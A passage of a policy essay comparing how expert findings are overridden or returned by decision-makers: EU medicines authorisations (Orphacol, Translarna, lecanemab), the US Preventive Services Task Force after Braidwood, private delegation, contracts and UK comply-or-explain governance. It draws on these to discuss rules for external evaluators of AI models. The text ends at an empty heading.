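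A duty to explain overrides therefore needs to come with protection for the advisers. Someone other than the decision-maker could appoint them, or the law could allow their removal only for stated cause. Fixed terms alone would not be enough. Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* reported that some of the advisers dismissed in 2025 had two or three years left to serve.

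## When the European Commission questions or rejects a medicines committee's opinion

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates most new kinds of medicine, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether companies may sell them. EU law provides for a single scientific evaluation by the agency, so the Commission, unlike the FDA or the EPA, has no review of its own to compare with an opinion it doubts. It can reject the opinion and explain why, or send it back to the agency's experts with questions.

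### From the committee's opinion to the Commission's decision

A company applies to EMA, whose human medicines committee has 210 days to reach an opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. National governments appoint most of the committee's members, so the Commission cannot dismiss a committee it dislikes the way the EPA's administrator has. The committee also does more than an FDA panel usually does. It judges whether the medicine meets the legal test for authorisation and, if so, proposes the conditions of use and the label text.

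A company that disagrees with the opinion can ask for a re-examination. It has 60 days to submit its grounds for the request, and the committee has another 60 to reconsider. Both must work from the data that existed when the committee gave its first opinion, so the company can reanalyse an old trial but cannot bring in a new one.

Under the original text of Regulation 726/2004 on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, EMA has 15 days to send the final opinion to the Commission, which then has 15 days to draft a decision. If the draft departs from the opinion, the Commission must attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences" and send it to the national governments and the company. The FDA does not have to give its panels such an explanation. As at the EPA, the explanation comes while others can still object, but the regulation does not give the general public a chance to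 comment on the draft.

A standing committee of national officials then considers the draft. Governments have 22 days to comment in writing and can ask for a meeting. If their comments raise important new scientific questions that EMA has not addressed, the chairman must suspend the procedure and send the application back to the agency. Otherwise the Commission has 15 days after the committee stage ends to make the final decision. If everyone uses the full time and nobody asks for more, the decision comes about 67 days after the medicines committee's opinion.

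The standing committee votes on the Commission's draft, not the experts' opinion. To support or oppose the draft, it needs a qualified majority, which is 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If it opposes the draft or cannot reach a position, the Commission may take the draft to an appeal committee, also made up of national representatives. A qualified majority against the draft there is supposed to block it. If the appeal committee cannot reach a position either, the Commission is free to decide, so a divided vote favours its proposal.

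### What the 2026 law changes

The EU has just replaced Regulation 726/2004. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a paediatric research network, reports that the new regulation enters into force on December 23, 2026, and that most of the reform applies from December 2028.

The negotiators' final compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures* (2026), keeps the duty to explain differences in detail and shortens the 15-day steps to 12 days. It also lets the Commission return an opinion to the agency "in duly justified cases". The old regulation expressly provided for a return only when a government's comments raised new questions, although the Commission could ask the medicines committee for an opinion on any scientific matter. Under the compromise text, the Commission may still return an opinion because of a government's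 comments but no longer has to.

The Commission had already been returning opinions with questions, so the new wording mainly gives the practice a clearer basis. The article does not limit how many times the Commission may return an opinion or set a deadline for the agency's answer. It also does not require the Commission to publish its questions.

### Orphacol: a refusal that failed on the law

Orphacol contains cholic acid, a treatment for rare liver disorders that can kill children who do not get proper care in the first weeks or months of life. Its maker, Laboratoires CTRS, relied on a simplified route for substances that doctors in the EU have used for at least ten years with recognised benefit and acceptable safety, and submitted no clinical trials of its own. French hospitals had prepared cholic acid for individual patients from 1993 to 2007.

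CTRS applied in October 2009. The medicines committee gave a favourable opinion in December 2010 and a revised one, also favourable, in April 2011. In July the Commission nevertheless put forward a draft refusal. The standing committee opposed the draft in October, as did the appeal committee in November. CTRS sued the Commission in January 2012 for failing to decide, and on May 25 the Commission formally refused the authorisation. The company sued again in July. The General Court of the European Union gave the case priority and annulled the refusal on July 4, 2013, according to its press release *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decision* (2013).

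The Commission lost on three grounds. It had argued that the use of medicines prepared in hospitals could not count as well-established use, but the court disagreed because doctors had prescribed these preparations under strict supervision to meet patients' special needs. Brick Court Chambers' *General Court annuls decision of the Commission to refuse marketing authorisation* (2013), a note from the chambers of the company's barrister, adds that the court found the French use systematic and well documented.

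The second ground concerned gaps in the data. In exceptional circumstances, EU law exempts an applicant from supplying comprehensive data, but the Commission argued that a company relying on well-established use could not also claim this exemption. The court held that a company could do both. Doctors had diagnosed only 90 patients when CTRS applied, 19 of whom were receiving treatment in France. The medicines committee had also concluded that a controlled trial would be unethical because it would expose patients to serious liver damage or death, and the Commission had not disputed this.

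The Commission also argued that authorising Orphacol would undermine the EU's rules on children's medicines and its protection of innovation. The court rejected this argument too. It did not rule on CTRS's complaint that the Commission had broken the rules on votes by national governments, because it had already found for CTRS on all three other points. The voting rules had recently changed. García Molyneux (2013) points out in *Orphacol*, a law-journal note on the case, that under the old rules the Commission could resubmit a proposal that governments had opposed in the Council.

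The Commission had disputed the legal route by which CTRS sought authorisation, a question judges can settle without weighing medical evidence. None of the three grounds concerned whether cholic acid works, so the judgment is a poor guide to what an EU court would do if the Commission rejected the committee's science.

The judges annulled the Commission's refusal of Orphacol but could not authorise the drug themselves, so the Commission had to decide again. It authorised Orphacol in September 2013, 29 months after the committee's second favourable opinion. Patients in France were better protected from the delay than those elsewhere, because French authorities had allowed the use of Orphacol capsules since 2007.

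### Translarna: fourteen more months on sale

Translarna is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in boys with a "nonsense" mutation, which makes their cells stop building the muscle protein dystrophin too early. In July 2014 it received a conditional authorisation, which lets patients have a drug before the evidence is complete. In return, its maker, PTC Therapeutics, had to carry out further studies.

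The first of these failed to confirm a benefit but suggested that patients whose walking was already declining might respond better. A second trial enrolled 360 patients and focused on the 185 who fitted that description. EMA's *Translarna* reports that over 72 weeks the distance they could walk in six minutes fell by about 82 metres on the drug and 90 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. PTC also compared treated patients in one registry with untreated patients in another. The treated patients seemed to keep walking for longer, but the registries differed in several ways and covered different periods, and the committee thought the comparison inconclusive.

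In September 2023 the medicines committee recommended that the Commission not renew the authorisation, and it confirmed this on January 25, 2024, after a re-examination. On May 24 the Commission sent the matter back, asking whether the data were comprehensive enough to judge the drug's benefits and risks, and whether additional data gathered outside clinical trials, including three recent publications, might change the committee's conclusion.

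The first question was sensible for a conditional authorisation, which exists for drugs whose evidence is still incomplete. The publications were a weaker reason for going back to the experts. According to EMA (2024), one publication pooled three trials that the committee had already assessed, another measured how much 12 clinicians agreed about using the drug, and the third described a new patient registry. The committee found nothing in them that could outweigh the failed trials. It also considered letters from parents, patient groups and doctors, as well as reports on individual patients.

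At about the same time, EMA was also responding to a March 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court on conflicts of interest among the experts it consults, in a case about another company's medicine. EMA convened a new advisory group of neurologists and people with experience of Duchenne, which meant returning the Translarna review to an earlier stage. It would have had the same reason to do this if the Commission had asked no questions.

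The committee dealt with both matters in another negative opinion on June 27. PTC asked for re-examination again in July, and in October the committee reached the same conclusion for the fourth time. PTC Therapeutics (2025) announced on March 28, 2025, that the Commission had adopted the negative opinion.

Translarna's authorisation stayed valid throughout, so the drug remained on sale for 14 months after the committee confirmed its negative opinion and for more than 18 months after it first issued one. On the ordinary timetable of about 67 days, the Commission would have decided by the beginning of April 2024, so the disputed review added about a year.

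The experts' answer to the Commission accounted for very little of the 14 months. They gave it within five weeks, while also considering the new advisory group's views. The second re-examination took much of the summer and early autumn. It probably resulted more from the court ruling, which had reopened the original review, than from the Commission's questions. For about nine months, the committee had delivered its latest opinion and was waiting for the Commission to act. The Commission may have spent some of that time in discussions with national governments, but a tighter deadline for the experts would not have shortened the wait.

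Patients and their families had good reason to want a careful review, because Translarna was the only authorised treatment for their form of a fatal disease when the Commission asked its questions. Losing access would be hard for a family that believed the drug was working. The committee objected because it had failed to see a benefit, not because it had found a new danger. But health systems kept paying for a drug that had failed two trials meant to confirm its effect. PTC could still seek sales after the decision, since the Commission indicated that individual countries could use other provisions of EU law to keep supplying the drug.

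The court ruling suggests a different lesson, which is to check experts' interests before they start work. Finding experts without conflicts can be difficult when only a few people understand a disease. The compromise text of the new regulation suggests that EMA could let an expert with a conflict offer observations before an assessment is finished, but keep that person out of the discussion and the decision. This seems better than losing the expertise or discovering years later that the review needs repeating.

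### Lecanemab: an unchanged answer and two inconclusive votes

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, clears amyloid plaque from the brain, as aducanumab does. In its main trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease, scores on an 18-point dementia scale worsened over 18 months by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo. In July 2024 the medicines committee decided that this small difference did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain, and recommended refusal.

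At the re-examination, the manufacturer, Eisai, asked for a narrower authorisation. People with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant had the highest risk of these side effects, so the company proposed excluding them and reanalysed its results without the 274 such participants. EMA (2024) gives the figures for the remaining 1,521. Brain swelling affected 8.9% of those on the drug, compared with 12.6% of all treated patients, and small bleeds affected 12.9%, compared with 16.9%. Scores still worsened less on the drug than on placebo, by 1.22 points compared with 1.75. On November 14 the committee recommended authorisation for this narrower group, with regular brain scans and a controlled access programme.

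In January 2025 the Commission asked the committee whether the opinion needed to change because of safety information that had become available since November, and whether the instructions for reducing the risks were clear enough for doctors to follow correctly. In February the committee answered that its opinion did not need updating.

These were good questions to return to the experts, because the committee could not have considered information that did not exist in November, and the Commission was about to authorise a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain. The FDA had not gone back to its panel about aducanumab. An answer that leaves an opinion unchanged can still be useful, because the decision-maker learns that the experts have seen the new evidence and do not find it alarming.

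The member states' standing committee failed to reach a position on the Commission's proposal to authorise lecanemab, and the Commission referred the matter to the appeal committee, as Alzheimer Europe's *The European Commission refers lecanemab decision to Appeal Committee* (2025) reported on April 1. The appeal committee also returned "no opinion" on April 7, which left the Commission free to decide. It authorised lecanemab on April 15.

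The authorisation came five months after the favourable opinion, about twelve weeks later than under the ordinary timetable. Waiting for the experts' answer accounts for only part of the delay, since almost seven weeks passed between EMA's announcement of that answer and the authorisation.

Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025) describes the patient organisation's objection to the delay. The organisation pointed out that regulators in places including the United States, Britain and Japan had already approved the drug, and it wanted patients to weigh the risks with their own doctors. Early Alzheimer's can progress past the stage at which lecanemab is suitable, so even a short delay could leave some people unable to take it. For most patients, the loss from the twelve-week delay was probably modest, because the drug's average benefit over 18 months was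 small.

The governments' votes are harder to justify as a safeguard in this case. They delayed the decision without changing it, and an inconclusive vote gives the experts nothing to respond to. However, a qualified majority could have stopped the authorisation, and some governments may reasonably have wanted a say over a drug whose scans and infusions their health systems would have to provide.

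### What each route cost and protected

The Commission eventually followed the medicines committee in all three cases, but the delays fell on different people.

| Medicine | Committee's opinion | Commission's response | Time from opinion to final outcome | Status meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphacol | Favourable, April 2011 | Refused, then authorised after losing in court | 29 months | No EU authorisation |
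| Translarna | Negative, January 2024 | Returned with questions, then adopted | 14 months | On sale |
| Lecanemab | Favourable, November 2024 | Returned with questions, then adopted | 5 months | No EU authorisation |

The Orphacol refusal was the slowest route and protected patients least. The Commission had a legitimate concern in defending its reading of the rules on evidence and innovation, but the court found that reading wrong. Independent review protected the company and the experts' opinion. The court decided the second lawsuit in just under a year, faster than in the American air-quality cases, though that is still a long wait for a newborn with liver disease.

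Returning an opinion for reconsideration is usually gentler than rejecting it. The experts keep control of the science, and the decision-maker gets an answer to a specific doubt without having to invent its own scientific argument. In both cases here, the committee answered fairly quickly. If the Commission had instead rejected the lecanemab opinion because of new safety information, it would have made a medical judgment that the committee was better qualified to make.

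A decision-maker can also ask questions to avoid deciding. García Molyneux's note cites a September 2013 ruling on genetically modified organisms, in which the EU's General Court held that the Commission could not "in a dilatory manner, repeatedly request opinions" from the EU's food safety agency while it waited for new data. That case involved a different procedure, so the ruling may not apply to medicines. A court can also rule against such delay only after much of it has happened, so a fixed limit in the law is more useful.

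The effect of a return depends largely on what the company may do while it waits. Eisai could not sell lecanemab in the EU until the Commission decided, so it had good reason to want quick answers. PTC could keep selling Translarna, so each month of further review was worth money to it. Each drug's status stayed the same until the Commission acted, which favoured caution for the new drug and continued sales for the old one. Under the compromise text of the new regulation, ordinary authorisations that last five years explicitly remain valid while the Commission considers an application to renew them.

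External evaluators of AI models will face both situations. If an evaluator finds before release that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the developer must delay the release while the evaluator considers the developer's questions, the developer has a reason to ask only questions that justify the delay. If the model is already in use and can stay in use, every question gives the developer more time to sell it.

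A rule for AI could therefore let the decision-maker send a finding back to the evaluator once, to answer stated questions or consider new evidence, and give each of them a deadline. If the decision-maker missed its deadline, the evaluator's latest finding would take effect. The rule would also need to cover the use of already released models during the wait. EU law could have let existing patients stay on Translarna while stopping doctors from starting new ones on it. An AI rule could similarly let current customers keep using a model while barring the developer from adding customers or giving the model more powerful tools.

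## A US health panel whose ratings bind insurers

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts, can create a legal duty without an official's approval, whereas an opinion from the EU's medicines committee has no legal effect until the European Commission acts on it. If the task force gives a preventive service, such as a cancer screening, an A or B rating, most health insurers must eventually pay for it in full. The Supreme Court upheld this system in 2025 because the health secretary could remove the panel's members and block their ratings.

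### How a grade becomes an obligation

The task force chooses a topic, reviews the research, publishes a draft for public comment and then votes on a grade. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), an A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. Services with little or no net benefit get a C or a D, and an I means the evidence is insufficient. More than 40 services have an A or a B, including screening for lung and breast cancer, statins, and nicotine patches.

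These grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most insurers and employers' health plans to cover services graded A or B without charging patients. The health secretary sets the interval before the requirement takes effect, which must be at least a year. Lower grades don't bind insurers, who can choose whether to cover those services.

By law, the task force must review cost-effectiveness as well as medical evidence. But the panel has long kept cost out of its grades because an A or a B triggers coverage, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), a commentary from an association of health researchers. Congress in effect made the spending decision once for every service that earns an A or a B. Insurers cannot reargue it each time, but they must cover an expensive drug with a moderate benefit just as they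 would a cheap test. A capability threshold with a fixed consequence would involve the same trade-off.

### Advisers who became officers

Braidwood Management, which runs a health and wellness centre with about 70 employees, did not want its health plan to cover some of the services. It sued with several other businesses and individuals, arguing that the task force's members held office unconstitutionally.

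The Constitution's Appointments Clause covers federal officials who exercise significant authority. The President nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them, while a department head may appoint inferior officers if Congress allows it. Advisers are not officers, but the 2010 law turned the task force's members into officers by giving their grades legal force. The government kept treating them as advisers. The director of a small agency within the health department continued to choose them, although only a department head could lawfully do so. In June 2023, during the lawsuit, the health secretary personally reappointed all the members.

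That was enough only if the members were inferior officers, meaning that a Senate-confirmed official directed and supervised their work. The 2010 law requires the panel's members and recommendations to be independent and, as far as practicable, free from "political pressure". A federal appeals court concluded that the panel could not have this independence while a politician supervised it, and ruled that the members were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed.

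### The power to remove and the power to block

On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion held that the members were inferior officers because the health secretary controlled them in two ways.

The secretary can remove the panel's members at any time, since no law says otherwise. Kavanaugh described how the secretary could use this power to stop a rating during the year before it takes effect: ask the panel to withdraw it, dismiss members who refuse, and ask their replacements to withdraw it. The secretary can also block a rating directly. The law requires insurers to cover services whose ratings are "in effect", and the Court held that the secretary's general authority over the public health service includes declaring that a rating is not in effect. The secretary could also issue a regulation under which no rating takes effect until the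 secretary approves it.

The Court read "independent" to mean mainly that members must not act for the universities, hospitals and professional bodies that employ them. Even if the word also meant free from political influence, it would protect members only while they drafted a recommendation, and the secretary could still block it.

The panel's ratings kept their legal force because the secretary, a politician, could prevent them from taking effect, which makes them weaker than they look. The Court did not limit the secretary's grounds for blocking a rating or require an explanation, as a rule presuming that ratings stand would. General administrative law might require reasons when the secretary blocks a rating directly, but it is less likely to do so when the secretary replaces panel members and the new members change the rating.

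There is a good argument for some such control, because insurers pass on much of the cost of free services through premiums, and the volunteers who create that cost do not answer to voters. Kavanaugh wrote approvingly of systems in which experts make an impartial first decision and an accountable official then makes a "transparent decision" of their own. The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025) emphasized the ruling's drawback, arguing that the ruling saved free coverage but emboldened the secretary.

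### The dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, thought Congress had meant the task force to be independent of the health secretary, presumably because it believed experts could judge the evidence better than the secretary. The government had also considered the task force independent until the lawsuit forced it to find the task force a supervisor. The supporting agency's website said that the task force's work did not need the department's approval.

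Thomas also denied that the secretary could appoint the members. The government had derived that power from two laws. One told the agency's director to "convene" the panel, and the other, a 1966 reorganisation plan, transferred the functions of the public health service's officers to the secretary. Thomas argued that convening a group does not mean appointing it, and that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bypass the Senate. The one-year interval let the secretary decide when insurers had to comply, but not whether they had to.

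Thomas probably described what Congress expected in 2010 more accurately than the majority did, since the majority's reading gives the word "independent" little meaning. But under his dissent, the Senate would have had to confirm 16 unpaid volunteers before their ratings could bind anyone. Thomas also thought the President could dismiss the members at will and perhaps cancel their decisions, so the panel would still have been subject to politics. All nine justices placed the panel under a political official, though they disagreed about which one.

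### What Kennedy did with two health panels

The department abruptly cancelled the task force's July 2025 meeting, due the month after the ruling. A government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and the March 2026 meeting did not take place either. In May, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed two of the panel's leaders, and in September he named eight new members, half the panel, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). The new members include specialists in heart disease, cancer and radiology. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, called the new membership a significant departure from tradition and asked that primary care remain central to the panel's work.

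The task force considered recommendations on November 19, 2026, for the first time since March 2025. Its earlier ratings still bound insurers during those 20 months, but it could not add new ones or withdraw outdated ones. The Court had described a secretary who reviews a rating and takes responsibility for blocking it. If the panel never meets, it issues no ratings for the secretary to review, so the secretary never has to defend blocking one.

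AcademyHealth thought the November meeting went well in many respects. The department livestreamed much of it, and members pressed the central question of whether a service does more good than harm for people without symptoms. The problems came from decisions made outside the panel. AcademyHealth cites a Washington Post report in which some members said department officials had removed references to race and ethnicity from the cervical cancer recommendation. Members asked to put the text out for public comment again, but officials told them the changes were only editorial. The public cannot judge whether that was true without the original wording.

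All 16 members now serve under waivers of the conflict-of-interest rules, according to documents obtained by the news site STAT. The department used to ask candidates to sell investments that posed a conflict. The agency's director said it would not publish members' financial conflicts because their disclosure forms are confidential. Such conflicts matter more on a panel whose grades can guarantee sales of a test than on one that only advises.

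Kennedy went further with the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose vaccine recommendations also determine what insurers must cover. By regulation, those recommendations take effect only after the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who answers to Kennedy, adopts them. Kennedy still dismissed the whole committee in 2025 and chose a new one. Choosing new members can get an official the recommendations he wants, whereas a veto can only block those he opposes.

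In March 2026 a federal judge blocked Kennedy's appointments to the vaccine committee in a suit by the American Academy of Pediatrics and others (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS For Its Vaccine*, 2026). The judge also halted the government's January changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. Techdirt, a blog highly critical of Kennedy, found no indication that even the new committee had asked for those changes. President Trump later signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

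The government appealed the block, and its lawyer told the appeals court on October 6 that the order was keeping the committee from meeting (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). One appeals judge could not tell what legal authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. A similar suit over the task force could be harder to win because Congress has exempted the task force from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership on advisory panels.

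The air-quality committee also lost all its members after a change of administration, though its advice does not bind anyone. Giving a panel's findings legal force therefore does not protect its members, and gives an official more reason to want different members.

### When the expert body is private

US law also limits how much regulatory power the government can give to private organisations. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which private coal boards proposed prices, because a federal commission could approve, change or reject them.

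The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided on the same day as *Braidwood*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private nonprofit forecasts how much money the fund will need each quarter, and the FCC uses the forecast to set the companies' payments. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued among other things that the FCC had unlawfully given a private company power to set what amounted to a tax. The Court disagreed, again by six to three, because the FCC remains in control: it appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its forecasts.

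A court would probably strike down a federal law that barred a developer from releasing a model once a private evaluator found that the model had crossed a capability threshold, if no agency could review that finding. If the evaluator had a continuing federal role, its leaders might count as improperly appointed federal officers. If it were purely private, it would be regulating another company without an agency in control. Both limits apply to federal power, so a state law would face somewhat different limits.

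Congress could solve both problems by letting a federal agency reject the finding, which could still have considerable influence. Under the FCC's rules, the nonprofit's forecast counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days, and the Court upheld the scheme with that default in place. An AI law could probably let an evaluator's finding take effect similarly unless the agency acted by a deadline.

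A duty to publish reasons for an override also looks safe, since it leaves the agency free to decide. Strict limits on the grounds for an override are riskier. The Court stressed in *Braidwood* that the secretary must have discretion to review the panel's decisions, and an agency that could correct only clerical errors would have very little discretion. This affects how hard a bill on AI evaluators can make it to override their findings.

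If the evaluator were a federal panel, Congress could protect its members from dismissal more easily than their findings from review. *Braidwood* relied on an earlier case about patent judges, whom the government could remove only for cause. In that case, the Court treated the judges as inferior officers because the head of the patent office could review their rulings. If an AI panel's members had similar protection, the main option for an official who disliked a finding would be to overrule it openly.

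### Binding by contract

A developer can avoid these constitutional limits by signing a contract not to release a model that an evaluator finds over a threshold, because the evaluator's power then comes from the developer and not from the government. Companies already make similar promises. The buyer and seller of a business may agree that an independent accountant's figure will settle the price, and under many contracts, disputes go to an arbitrator. US courts generally enforce an arbitrator's award even if it contains factual mistakes, and set it aside only for reasons such as fraud, evident bias or the arbitrator exceeding the agreed powers. A contract could therefore make a finding harder to override than a federal statute probably could.

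The contract's weakness is enforcement. If the developer and the evaluator are the only parties, they can agree to change or cancel it at any time, and an evaluator that depends on the developer's fees may find it hard to refuse. An evaluator that sued over a broken promise might also struggle to prove a financial loss, and would then need to persuade a court to order the developer to stop, possibly after the release. A party with its own interest in safety would be a better enforcer. For example, a cloud provider could reserve the right to suspend a developer's computing after an adverse finding.

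A contract also binds only the developers that sign it, and the developer most determined to release a dangerous model has the least reason to sign. Congress could require every developer to sign, but the evaluator's power would then come from the government, and the constitutional objections would probably return.

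## Comply-or-explain rules in company governance

A comply-or-explain rule is less strict than a contract that binds a developer to an evaluator's finding, because the developer could still release the model if it published its reasons. Companies listed in London have worked under such a rule since 1993. Their shareholders are supposed to judge the explanations, but seem to have given them little attention.

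### From the Cadbury report to the current Code

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, investors had lost confidence in company accounts, especially after the wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck suddenly failed despite publishing accounts that looked healthy. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) set out a code of good practice for company boards. It recommended, for example, that no single person have unchecked power at the top of a company, and that every board have an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors, who take no part in running the business.

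Each listed company had to state in its annual report whether it complied with the code, and identify and explain any departures. Auditors would review only the parts of the statement that they could verify objectively. The Stock Exchange would enforce the reporting duty as a condition of listing and could publicly censure a company that ignored it. But the committee relied mainly on shareholders, and to a lesser extent on the press, to push companies to adopt the code.

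The committee preferred this to legislation because it expected a statute to set a minimum standard that boards would meet in letter but not in spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not support the code, which gave companies a reason to cooperate even if their shareholders were passive.

The FRC now maintains the code, and the current version, the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), has applied since January 2025. Companies must apply its broad principles but may depart from its more specific provisions if they explain why. One provision limits a chair to nine years on the board. The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) advises a company to describe the background to a departure, justify the alternative, and set out the risks and what the board is doing about them. The company should also say whether and when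 it intends to comply.

A company that gives no reason for departing from the governance code breaks the listing rules, but even a poor reason usually satisfies them. If the reason is poor, shareholders have to decide whether to question the board, vote against directors, sell their shares or do nothing.

### What companies write

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies, from December 1998 to June 2004, against eight provisions of the code then in force. For each departure, they recorded whether the company gave no reason, a general reason, or a specific one that an outsider could verify.

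Companies gave no reason for 17% of departures. For most provisions, they gave no reason for about two departures in ten, a general reason for six and a specific reason for two. In 1999, for example, Reuters told shareholders that it considered a senior independent director "unnecessary at present". BBA had given a better reason for the same departure a year earlier, explaining that three non-executive directors had joined within the past 12 months and the board wanted time to settle before choosing one for the role.

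The researchers did not judge whether a specific reason made business sense, so their count of good explanations is generous. *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), a later version of the study published in a law and economics journal, also reported that companies often used standard explanations and that there were problems with monitoring and enforcement.

Average compliance with a provision rose from 77% to 91% over the period. The share of companies that limited directors' notice periods to a year rose from 35% to 80%, though no law required it. Other pressures, including the Enron and WorldCom scandals, may have contributed, but the change is still substantial for a voluntary code.

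There was less evidence that companies used the rule's flexibility to adapt to changing circumstances. Most repeated the same explanation each year until they complied. The researchers found only one company that stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific, verifiable reason that was not temporary.

More recent figures come from the FRC's annual reviews of 100 companies. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that the number disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Part of the fall probably reflects fewer departures from a provision on executives' pensions, which once produced many but accounted for only three in 2025. In November 2026 the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported a rise to 39. The FRC did not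 treat the rise as a problem, but it found that explanations varied in quality and still needed to improve.

These totals cover only the departures that companies admit to. The FRC has found several companies that reported full compliance but had clearly departed from at least one provision. A low total may therefore reflect good governance, or boards that prefer to avoid questions.

A company can explain itself in detail and still delay compliance for years. The code recommends that an outside specialist help review the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC's example of a stronger explanation came from a company whose outside review had been due in 2021. Each year, the board had decided that the review would be of limited benefit because so many directors had changed, and it had used internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024. It promised to decide during 2025 how to conduct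 its next review. Shareholders could follow the board's reasoning but still would not know whether the outside review would ever take place.

The FRC has tried to make reports less formulaic. *The FRC’s Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting*, a commentary by ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, describes a change in the 2024 Code that encouraged companies to report on board decisions and their outcomes. In its 2026 review, the FRC found that companies still too often reported what a board had discussed or decided without explaining what had changed as a result.

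### How investors responded

Arcot and colleagues concluded that shareholders were largely indifferent to the quality of companies' explanations for not complying. Companies usually went straight from giving vague reasons to complying. If investors had pressed for better explanations, companies would probably have given specific reasons first, which suggests that any pressure was for compliance itself.

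The researchers also found that companies that complied or gave specific reasons had share returns about 5% a year higher than companies that departed from the code with general reasons or none. The gap exceeded 12% after they adjusted for company size and valuation. They took this as a sign that poor explanations can reveal poor governance, and that investors had not yet noticed. But the gap seems too large for governance alone to explain. The period included the technology boom and crash, and the researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

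The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors. Its shareholders could have read about this weakness in any annual report, but they apparently did not object until they had lost money. After Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, in 2004, it issued four profit warnings, and by July 2005 its shares had fallen nearly 40% behind the market. Under shareholder pressure, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

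Shareholders do sometimes reject a detailed explanation. In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline argued at length that it needed two-year notice periods to attract executives internationally and protect its intellectual property. Arcot and colleagues classed this as a good explanation. In May 2003 the company's shareholders narrowly voted down its pay report, largely because of the payoff its chief executive would receive if dismissed. The vote was only advisory, but the company later shortened the notice periods. In this case, investors could see that the departure from the code might cost them money.

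Investors can also make explanations worse by treating every departure as a fault. The FRC (2026) acknowledged that investors and their advisers had become suspicious of departures, so companies declared full compliance in standard wording even where another arrangement would have suited them better. A board has little reason to write a careful explanation if investors will ignore it or hold it against the company.

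Many of today's largest investors also lack the time to read these explanations closely. A contributor to *From principles to prosperity*, published by the Institute of Directors, a business association, was an "ardent supporter" of the comply-or-explain rule while at a large fund manager. The contributor now thinks it is past its "sell-by date", because index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have few resources for engaging with each one. Under the proposed alternative, companies would explain how they had applied the code's principles, without having to account for each provision they had not followed.

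It is unclear from voting figures how much pressure investors apply. According to the *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) from Glass Lewis, another firm that advises on votes, ten pay reports drew opposition of 20% or more in 2026, but shareholders defeated none. These votes concerned pay, so they are only indirect evidence of how investors respond to companies' explanations. They do show that defeats are rare even on a subject investors follow closely.

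### European supervisors and their guidelines

The EU uses a similar rule between public bodies. Its three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets issue guidelines to national financial supervisors. Under the 2010 regulations that created these authorities, each national supervisor has two months to confirm whether it complies or intends to comply with a new guideline. If it does not, it must give the authority its reasons. The authority must publish that the supervisor is not complying and may decide, case by case, to publish the reasons as well.

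In 2016, for example, British regulators told the European Banking Authority that they would follow its guidelines on bankers' pay, except for the requirement to apply the EU's bonus cap to smaller firms. They thought applying the cap to those firms would be disproportionate.

The explanation goes to the specialist authority that wrote the recommendation and can judge the reply. The authority does not share in a bank's profits, although the national supervisor giving the explanation may want to protect its own country's financial industry. With a two-month deadline, the authority learns of a disagreement much sooner than a shareholder who has to wait for an annual report.

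The authority cannot force a supervisor to follow a guideline just because the supervisor's reasons for not complying are weak. If the supervisor also appears to be breaking EU law, the authority can use a separate procedure. The public may never see the reasons, so outsiders can struggle to tell a principled objection from a favour to local banks.

### When the rule works

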